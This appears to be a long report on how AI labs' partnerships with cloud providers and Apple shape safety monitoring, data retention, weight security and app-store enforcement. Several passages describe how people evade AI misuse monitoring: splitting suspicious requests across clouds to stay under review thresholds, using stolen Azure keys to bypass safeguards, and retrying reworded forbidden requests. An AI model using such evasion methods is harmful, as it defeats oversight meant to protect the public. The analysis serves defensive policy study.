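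Anthropic did not tell investors to expect a long pause. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He thinks the filing played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, which was slightly more than he had concluded it would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, rejects a pause but writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

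Anthropic may soon face a harder test. On 2 November it added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules take months to satisfy and competitors do not wait, Anthropic will have to either break its framework or accept a much larger loss than it has so far.

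### Would competition create the same pressure anyway?

Much of the pressure not to delay a model probably comes from competition between labs. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, but no public evidence shows that an investor asked for the change.

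Competition also helps explain why the commitments exist. Amodei has said that a lab with too little capacity could lose customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom on safety. A lab that owned all its computers and had no outside investors would still face that race.

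The partners disagree about whether to slow down. Parekh reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call to slow down, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Public support is easy to give, and neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have offered to reduce Anthropic's payments if it slows down. Still, their support makes it harder to argue that every partner wants the next model as soon as possible.

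If all the labs slowed down together, as Amodei wants, one kind of pressure would ease but the other would remain. In the formula above, competition mostly affects L, the profit a lab loses by launching late, and that loss would shrink if no competitor could launch first. P would stay the same, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for every computer they delivered, and no reported term excuses it from paying if the government orders it to wait. It could use the computers to serve customers with older models, but it ordered much of its capacity for 2028 and beyond because it expected rapid growth. Unless the suppliers agreed to renegotiate, Anthropic would have to pay for that capacity while the law held back the growth it was meant to serve.

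## Who guards a model that runs on a partner's cloud?

The cloud companies that sell computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to the labs' models. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud instead of directly through Anthropic, a company still has to watch for misuse, such as the business or someone who stole its account using Claude to plan a cyberattack. Which company monitors for misuse, and how much it can see, depends on the cloud and sometimes on the model.

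The three most important cloud services are Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock, and Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure that offers AI models. Their rules changed several times in 2026, largely because Anthropic attached conditions to its strongest models.

### One request, four routes

Suppose engineers at a bank ask Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, to look for security flaws in their payment software. A criminal trying to break into the bank might send almost the same request.

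If the bank buys Claude directly, Anthropic handles all the safeguards. It knows the customer, screens the request with classifiers (programs that estimate how harmful a request or answer is) and can close the account. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it also keeps the request and the answer for 30 days. Its staff normally can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can after automated systems flag a conversation. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

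On Bedrock, AWS does nearly all of this instead. The bank's administrator must first choose a setting that lets AWS keep requests for human review, because Bedrock rejects requests with an error under any stricter setting. AWS stores each accepted request and its answer for up to 30 days and runs automated classifiers on them, and its employees may read anything the classifiers flag. AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* not to share the stored material with the lab. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend the customer from one model or from all of Bedrock.

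Foundry works almost the other way round. Microsoft handles the login and the bill, but Anthropic operates the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The bank can choose to have Anthropic run some of the less powerful Claude models on Azure's machines. Fable runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so the bank's request leaves Azure. In both cases Anthropic's systems screen the request and Anthropic reviews what they flag.

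According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft warned in its documentation in July 2026 that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, even when Azure hosted the model. InfoQ also reported that a consultant said a big Dutch bank had ruled out Claude on Foundry because of how the service handled data. Anthropic now keeps flagged content from the Azure-hosted models on Azure, and stores only records such as classifier scores and billing data elsewhere.

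Google Cloud falls between the two. The bank must accept a safety addendum before it can switch the model on. Google then logs every request and answer for up to 30 days, its employees may assess what the software flags, and it can suspend the bank from all its cloud services. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out these rules and adds that both Google and the model's maker run automated tools over the logs. In August 2026, Google Cloud had mentioned only its own tools, so the labs' part seems recent.

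Google tells customers of Fable 5 that they must share their data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs where Google stores them.

### The same lab's models under different rules

Microsoft, by contrast, runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself. It tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their requests and that the Azure versions do not interact with any service OpenAI operates.

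Microsoft's monitoring, as the company described it in 2025, starts with classifiers that rate each request and answer. Another system looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised Microsoft employee may read the material. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

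The table compares the standard arrangements for each lab's strongest models, before any exemptions.

| Model and route | Who identifies the customer | Who screens requests | What they keep | Whose staff can read flagged requests | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything, for 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Everything, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS |
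| Claude on Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Everything, for 30 days | Anthropic | Presumably either company |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google and Anthropic | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google | Google |
| OpenAI models from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Abuse logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Flagged requests, for up to 30 days | Nobody; the checks are automated | AWS |
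| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Flagged requests needed for human review | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Google | Google and OpenAI | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google | Google |

Anthropic has set one minimum for its strongest models, and every cloud applies some version of it, but each cloud treats OpenAI's models differently. Google logs every request to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, while AWS keeps only what its classifiers flag and does not have people review it. A model is as dangerous on AWS's Bedrock as on Google Cloud, so the difference probably comes from what OpenAI negotiated with each provider.

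The rules also vary by model. AWS keeps nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model. Google logs all requests to recent Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers approved security work.

All of this describes what the companies have told customers they may do. It doesn't show how many people review flagged requests at each company, or how often those reviewers catch anyone.

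### What a lab misses

Anthropic explains well why it wants requests stored. Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A state espionage campaign may consist of many tasks that each look like ordinary programming. Software that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it will miss both.

Spreading an attack over several clouds causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose every company investigates any customer who sends 300 suspicious requests in a week. An attacker could send 600 without being investigated by sending 200 each through Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud.

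If the campaign used Claude, Anthropic might still spot part of it. Anthropic reviews the traffic on Foundry, and if it also receives the findings from its tools on Google Cloud, it could connect 400 of the 600 requests and start an investigation. It couldn't see the 200 on Bedrock. If the campaign used an OpenAI model, OpenAI would be worse off, because neither AWS nor Microsoft shows it any requests.

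An attacker could try the same trick by opening several accounts with the lab. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, lists one person posing as many users among the main threats from customers. But when all the accounts are with the lab, it at least has the records it would need to connect them.

Cloud providers could fix much of this without handing over anyone's conversations. AWS, for example, could tell Anthropic that it had suspended a customer for trying to write malware, and pass on the payment details or network addresses involved. AWS's promise not to share requests and answers with labs would not obviously forbid this, though privacy law and customer contracts might. Its published rules do not mention such warnings. Cloud providers are unlikely to share lists of suspicious customers with their direct competitors, so the lab would be the natural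 place to collect the warnings, as the only company that does business with all of them.

Anthropic also loses a way to improve its models. A lab that sees how people get round its safeguards can train the next version to resist those methods. If new methods appear first on Bedrock, Anthropic depends on AWS to recognise and report them.

Ansari's survey covers twenty methods for monitoring models, verifying what is running and enforcing rules, fifteen of which already have commercial technology behind them. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and a lab whose model runs on someone else's machines has limited means of checking that it does.

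### What a cloud can see, and the stolen Azure accounts

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, and often also knows which servers a customer rents and where its staff normally log in from. An account that has run a shop's website for years and suddenly sends thousands of requests from another continent would stand out to the provider, but perhaps not to a lab that received only the text of the requests.

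Ansari draws on earlier work by Lennart Heim and colleagues, who argued that cloud companies could help enforce AI rules because they already secure the machines, keep records and can cut customers off. That work was mainly about training models, where a customer books a huge block of computing for weeks. Checking who is behind millions of small, automated requests is harder.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using keys stolen from paying Azure customers to reach OpenAI's models, bypassing the safeguards and selling the access to others. Microsoft had discovered the activity that July. It revoked the access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that people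 had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

OpenAI could not easily have caught this group, because it does not see requests on Azure. Microsoft had the requests, the account records and the affected customers' contact details, as well as the money and lawyers to pursue people in several countries. This is reasonable evidence that a platform can guard a lab's model well, but weaker evidence that the partnership made the model safer overall. Thieves also steal keys to the labs' own services, and OpenAI might have responded in much the same way if its own keys had been stolen.

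Stricter identity checks, like those Microsoft has since proposed, would help against people who open accounts under false names, but much less against a thief using a real customer's account. The best defence against such a thief is to notice a change in how the account is used, which requires keeping a record of its normal use.

### How Anthropic changed the clouds' rules

In April 2026, AWS still told Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated and that no person would see their requests. That ended on 9 June, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for what it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. The first were Mythos 5, released only to selected customers, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards against cyber and biological misuse.

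At first, guarding a model on a partner's cloud meant sending customer data to the lab. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the models only if they let AWS pass their requests and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS.

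Some large customers balked, including Microsoft, which is also a partner. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic handled data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

By October the arrangement on Bedrock had changed. AWS's *Data retention* describes the data-sharing setting as a leftover that no longer sends any data to a lab. AWS staff now carry out the review because, according to AWS, the model's provider requires it as a condition of access.

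This is one of the clearest cases of a partnership changing safety oversight, because the companies documented both the rule and the change. AWS did not review customers' requests until Anthropic made review a condition of selling the model. On Google Cloud, large customers with a negotiated contract are exempt by default from having Google log their requests to most of its own Gemini models, but Google logs everything the same customers send to Claude Fable, apparently because of Anthropic's condition.

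Anthropic also gave something up. It wanted to analyse requests together to find patterns, but on Bedrock it now relies on AWS to do that. AWS may do it just as well, but it has less experience of Claude's weaknesses and can't compare the requests with those Anthropic receives elsewhere.

The labs also keep some control over who can use their models. In May 2026, Microsoft told customers that Anthropic alone decided who could access Mythos Preview, an early version of its most powerful model, and that defensive security work had priority. In September, AWS (2026) noted that extra access rules apply to Covered Models wherever customers buy them, including on its cloud for the US government. Choosing customers carefully is useful when the lab will not see what they do afterwards, but it cannot help if an approved customer later loses control of its access keys.

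### Customers who leave no records

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let another company keep what they send to a model, so labs and cloud providers offer them zero data retention, meaning requests and answers are not stored after processing. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can look for patterns in past requests later. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review.

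Some customers can also avoid human review. On Azure, approved customers can have Microsoft stop storing their requests for its staff to read, though Microsoft admits this may make its abuse detection less accurate. Automated checks continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer or ask it to accept human review again. For most models, Google exempts customers with negotiated contracts from human review by default.

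These exemptions go mostly to large, established organisations, which are less likely than a stranger with a new account to misuse a model on purpose, but are also attractive targets for thieves. Someone who steals an exempt customer's keys probably gets the exemption too, and therefore some of the least closely watched access available. Anthropic has written that companies' stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring the companies' traffic.

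A lab usually decides which customers qualify for zero data retention, even on a partner's cloud. Anthropic manages it for Claude on Bedrock, and Google also requires the lab's approval. On its own service, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to companies that have done nothing wrong but could also alert a customer that has.

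In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns without reading anyone's conversations. The customer keeps the requests on machines it controls, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related requests and send OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of any problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can then restrict the customer, who can share the content to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's 30-day rule, then two months old.

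Anthropic announced its own version the following month. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store their logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of weapons development, cyberattacks or stolen credentials and reports what it finds to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure are due to get equivalent controls.

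The two systems protect against different people. Anthropic's should work well when someone has stolen a customer's keys, because the customer gets the warning and has a strong reason to act. It is less useful if the customer is misusing the model, or if the employee who reads the warnings is involved. OpenAI's system sends the lab a signal whether or not the customer wants it to, but the lab's staff have to decide whether to cut someone off without seeing what that person wrote. A security firm testing its client's defences could look like a criminal, and OpenAI would need the firm's help to tell the difference.

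Neither design solves the problem of an attack spread over several clouds. Software that searches one customer's private store cannot compare it with another customer's unless the lab collects and links the signals from each search.

Anthropic also relaxed its rule before the replacement was ready, giving eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system arrived. AWS lists that concession as lasting until 31 December 2026. In June, Anthropic had argued that it needed stored requests to detect the most serious misuse of these models. The concession leaves it without those requests from eligible customers for up to four months.

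Competition probably contributed to this. OpenAI had just promised businesses that they could use its best models without giving up their privacy, and Anthropic says that many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with its own rule. But it is hard to blame the cloud partners, because Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers as well as them, and banks that bought Claude directly would have made the same complaints. Those banks also have large security teams, so Anthropic took less of a risk with them than it would have with the general public.

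### Who can reach the weights?

The company running a model can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot cut off someone who has copied the model's weights.

A cloud's machines have to hold a model's weights in usable form to answer requests, and two groups of people could try to exploit that. Technicians and guards can physically reach the machines. Administrators can log in to the systems that manage them, move work from one machine to another and sometimes change the records of who did what.

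Several technical measures make theft harder. AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", a design meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' data, apart from the abuse checks described above. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of a chip, which must first prove that it is running approved software. These measures reduce the number of people a lab has to trust, but it is very hard to keep out someone who has unlimited time alone with a machine.

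Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, and in 2025 it stated that it hosted the models on Azure entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the labs that made them. Microsoft has no need to steal models it already holds legally, so the main dangers are outside hackers and dishonest employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports that in 2026 Microsoft committed its whole cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models and infrastructure, in return for OpenAI's most capable models for its own security work. But OpenAI now sells through Amazon and Google too, so more companies presumably hold copies that thieves could target.

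No platform is reported to have a comparable licence to Claude's weights, but Amazon and Google need copies to run it. AWS keeps a separate account for each lab's models in every region where Bedrock operates, which suggests that copies are held in many places. Anthropic offers its strongest models through Microsoft's Foundry but keeps them on its own infrastructure, which reduces Microsoft's access. However, Anthropic rents much of its infrastructure from other companies, whose staff can still reach the machines.

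### Are a cloud's employees insiders?

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the rules are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect its weights from theft. The security rules came from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams."

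On 14 May, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy, defining them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It did not make clear whether an insider had to be an Anthropic employee.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, turned that gap into a public argument in November 2025. In Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the reasoning goes as follows:

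1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams.
2. The three companies offer Claude in many regions, so its weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, a team could get physical access to the machines and alter the records to hide it.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
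5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He was more worried that Anthropic's framework might not bind the company to what an ordinary reader would think it had promised.

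Two people at Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He did not explain how, saying he could not discuss specific partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this covered a theft that a cloud company's executives had approved, Clinton pointed to Anthropic's decision in May to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers.

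Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy, also considered the scenario out of scope. He pointed out that US government guidance on insider threats uses "insider" for more than a company's own employees. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and said his main concern at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

Habryka answered that on this reading the exclusion would cover some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the figure because he took "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to access the weights, and few people at the partners were. Under that narrower meaning, though, the exclusion would not cover a data centre manager who can reach the machines but is not authorised to access the weights, so Anthropic would have promised to stop that person too. Karnofsky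 conceded that he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process weights, and said he would push for a clearer version.

Habryka's argument about the text was the stronger one. A company cannot sensibly list corporate espionage teams as a threat it must resist and then silently exclude the companies best placed to carry out the espionage. His case that the weights were exposed is weaker because it rests on what outsiders assume about data centres. One step in it has not held up well, since Anthropic's current documentation shows that a model can be sold through Foundry without running on Microsoft's machines, though this doesn't weaken his case about Amazon or Google.

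Amazon and Google are less likely to approve the theft of an Anthropic model because each owns more than an eighth of the company and would be damaging its own investment. Both also train competing models, so they still have some incentive to steal one. A more realistic danger is probably a single administrator working for a foreign government, who would not be deterred by the harm to Amazon's finances. The ASL-3 standard excludes state-recruited insiders from the threats it covers, wherever they work.

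Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include security controls, but keeping the standard doesn't by itself settle whether it covers a partner's staff. Anthropic could settle that by defining "insider" in a sentence, and an outside auditor could check Clinton's assurance without publishing anything useful to a thief.

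## Who is responsible for safety when Apple uses another company's model?

Apple has a large say in which AI models reach the people who own its devices, though it owns no stake in a frontier lab and doesn't rent computers to one. OpenAI does nearly all of the safety work when Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, but under Apple's other deal, with Google, Apple does most of the work when Siri answers with one of the models Apple has built from Gemini. Apple publishes little about the results of that work.

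### Passing a question to ChatGPT

If Siri can't handle a question, it suggests sending the question to ChatGPT, and users can also ask for ChatGPT themselves, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). Once the user agrees, the question goes to a model that OpenAI trained, tested and taught what to refuse. OpenAI publishes the test results in reports called system cards.

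When Apple announced the deal in June 2024, it said it would hide users' IP addresses and that OpenAI would not store their requests. But OpenAI's usual data policies apply to people who link a ChatGPT account. An iPhone owner without an account therefore gets something close to the zero data retention that a bank has to apply for. If that person misuses the model, OpenAI has no account to close.

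No public evidence shows that Apple asked OpenAI to add a safeguard, run another test or hold back a model. Apple also never took up its planned observer seat on OpenAI's board, which might have given it early warning of safety disputes. The contract is secret, so Apple may have made demands that outsiders don't know about.

### Building Siri on Gemini

In January 2026 Google and Apple (2026) announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In their short statement, they promised to maintain Apple's privacy standards and did not mention safety testing.

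Apple presented five models that June. Two run on the device and three run on servers. Software called the System Orchestrator picks one for each request. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software.

Apple's executives played down Google's part. Craig Federighi, who runs software engineering, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, said Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data, then refined them by training them on the outputs of Google's best Gemini models, a technique called distillation.

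Cloud Pro's origins are less clear. Subramanya compared its quality to that of the best Gemini models, and MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* identifies it as the model most closely linked to Google. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the model behind the new Siri as a custom 1.2-trillion-parameter model built on Gemini technology. Apple writes that all its new models "shared a common initial foundation" but does not say who trained that foundation.

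Whether Cloud Pro began as a Gemini model matters for safety because a model can retain knowledge and behavior from the model it was built on. If it did, Google's training probably shaped what it refuses, and Apple's later training could have strengthened or weakened those refusals. Google publishes model cards for the Gemini models it releases, including results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but those results don't necessarily apply to a model that Apple has retrained and Google doesn't offer.

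Apple says it adjusts the models' behaviour itself. It sorts sensitive content into categories, trains the models to handle those categories in many languages, and adds guardrail models, separate filters for particular languages. People working with native speakers also attack the models to find weaknesses.

Apple's published scores come from graders who compared answers on instruction-following, truthfulness and presentation. They preferred the main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. Apple gave no figure for how often any model refuses a dangerous request, and its June account describes no test of whether Cloud Pro could help someone make a weapon or break into computers.

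Apple promised a technical report later that summer, but in August it had still released no benchmark results (*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*). In late October, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) found no model card for Core Advanced, the larger of the two on-device models, and compiled one from outside measurements.

| | ChatGPT through Siri | Apple's Gemini-based models |
|---|---|---|
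| Who trains the model | OpenAI | Apple, with Google's help; the division of work on Cloud Pro is unclear |
| Who adjusts its behaviour | OpenAI | Apple |
| Who tests it | OpenAI | Apple; any tests by Google are not public |
| Who publishes safety results | OpenAI | Apple described its methods at launch but gave no safety scores |
| Who can see requests | OpenAI, which stores them only for users who link an account | By design, nobody, unless the user agrees to share them |
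| Who answers for harm | Probably OpenAI first | Probably Apple first |

Neither contract is public, so any account of who would be responsible for harm is partly a guess. Apple would find it hard to blame Google for an answer that Siri gave under Apple's name, using a model Apple had adjusted. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model can also take on some of the original developer's legal duties.

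The deal changed who does the safety work for the models in Siri, but there is no public evidence that it changed how Google tests, releases or monitors its own Gemini models.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Requests that are too hard for the device go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple introduced in 2024. The device first checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, and it sends the request only if Apple has approved that software. It encrypts the request so that only an approved server can open it. The server runs the model, encrypts the answer for the device and deletes the request.

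Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself prevents access, so users don't have to rely on staff obeying a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no special way in, even to fix a fault.
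- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one person's requests without attacking the wider system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Until June 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, so Apple now has to protect requests against Google as well. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware involved. For parts that an attacker could use to extract data, it requires proof from at least two independent suppliers of what those parts are running.

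Apple introduced these protections gradually during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the regions and capacity involved were undisclosed and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

Apple publishes its Private Cloud Compute software for inspection, pays researchers who find flaws and gives them access to live servers in a research mode. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple let auditors and selected researchers in first, then opened its tools to everyone. Few cloud services are this open, but the inspection is about privacy. Researchers can confirm that a server deletes requests, but that doesn't tell them whether the model answers dangerous ones.

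Google's cloud runs both Claude Fable and Cloud Pro. Google logs every request to Claude Fable there, but if Apple's design works, Google can't read any requests to Cloud Pro.

### What Apple can still check

As with zero data retention, nobody can search deleted requests for signs of misuse. Suppose a filter blocks a forbidden request 95% of the time, and someone tries 50 differently worded versions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a filter that blocks one version is likely to block others. But without records, each attempt has to be judged separately, so the company can't notice that one account has made dozens of blocked attempts and close it.

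Apple would also struggle to ban that person, because under its 2024 design a phone can prove that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose phone it is.

Most of the remaining checks run when a user makes a request. Without opening Apple's model files, Simon observed a Mac running Core Advanced and found a separate safety process containing two small models. Judging by their names, one classifies requests and the other checks images. Simon also found references in the system log to a list of forbidden outputs and to settings for checking answers. Because the safety models are separate, Apple can update them without retraining the main model.

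Apple has also stopped outside developers from adding adapters, small sets of extra weights that tune the on-device model for a particular job. Simon thinks Apple did this because each update to the main model would have broken the adapters. The change removes one way to train away the model's safeguards.

A phone could also, for example, count blocked requests and make someone who keeps trying wait longer each time, without revealing to Apple what they asked. Apple's June descriptions don't mention anything like this.

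Users can volunteer some records. In October MacRumors found a setting in test software for the Apple TV that lets Apple "collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri" to improve its models. These interactions could help Apple find common mistakes, but people planning a crime are unlikely to turn the setting on. The setting also seems to conflict with Apple's statement in June that it doesn't train its foundation models on user interactions, unless Apple meant interactions that users had not agreed to share.

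Deleting requests seems reasonable for the on-device models. People ask an assistant about their messages, photos and health, and a store of those requests would attract thieves. The models are also weak. Apple advises developers not to use them for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, and Core Advanced came last of the four models Simon tested on maths.

Cloud Pro is harder to defend on those grounds, because Apple compares it to the best Gemini models and designed it to operate other software. Apple's choice is consistent with Anthropic's case for storing requests only if Cloud Pro is much less dangerous than Claude Fable. It may well be, but no one can tell from the scores Apple released in June.

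### The dispute over Grok

Apple has power over labs it has no deal with, because it decides which apps to allow in the App Store. It used that power in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's lab xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children and share them on X, Musk's social network.

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X from their app stores, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple warned xAI to fix Grok deepfakes or risk App Store removal*. Apple removed neither and said almost nothing in public. Its account became public in April, when NBC News obtained its letter to the senators.

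According to 9to5Mac's summary of that report, Apple acted after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It found that both apps broke its rules and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation. It then rejected an update to Grok because the changes didn't go far enough.

In a letter quoted in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, Apple wrote that when the developers tried again, X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok "remained out of compliance". Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after xAI set stricter limits on image generation, improved its filters and added monitoring. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes only one rejection before the approval, but the letter's wording suggests there were two.

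This is the best evidence that Apple has changed a lab's safeguards. Apple rejected particular versions of an app, and xAI then submitted stricter ones. But the account comes from Apple, which was defending itself to senators who had criticised it. Regulators and campaigners were also pressing xAI at the time, so it might have made some of the changes anyway. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) adds that users could easily get round some of the changes.

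Negotiating with xAI had some advantages over removing the Grok app, which the senators wanted. After a removal, Grok would still have worked on the web, and Apple would have had less leverage over xAI. But the app stayed available while the two companies argued, and because Apple kept its objections private, parents and other developers couldn't learn from them.

The ChatGPT deal may have made it more awkward for Apple to remove Grok. Musk's companies had sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, alleging that the deal shut out competing chatbots, and a ban would have given them a new complaint. No public evidence shows that this influenced Apple.

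App review can also miss changes to an app's model. Apple examines a version of an app, but Grok's model runs on xAI's servers, where xAI can change it without submitting an update. Apple would then have to learn of the change from complaints, news reports or its own tests.

### How well does Apple enforce its rules?

Apple bans "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, but outsiders keep finding them in its store. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). The next day, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several after the legal action.

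In October the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, published the results of a larger test. Its researchers set up accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and found 135 apps across the two companies' stores that could make such images. At least one was rated for children aged nine and over.

Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps before receiving the report and had acted against others that broke its rules, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). It said some developers add the banned features in an update after passing review, and that the researchers had used older software without its latest parental controls. Such updates explain how these apps get into the store, but they also confirm that a single review isn't enough.

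Apple takes a share of many app sales, so it can lose money by enforcing its rules. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) puts the revenue of apps advertised for nudifying images at more than $100 million. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, puts Apple and Google's combined revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion, but she campaigns against the apps and includes Grok, which people also use for many other things. Neither figure shows what Apple earned from nudify features.

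The senators asked Apple, Google and Meta to reply by 9 December. Grok was still in the App Store at the start of that month.

### Apple, OpenAI and the other chatbots

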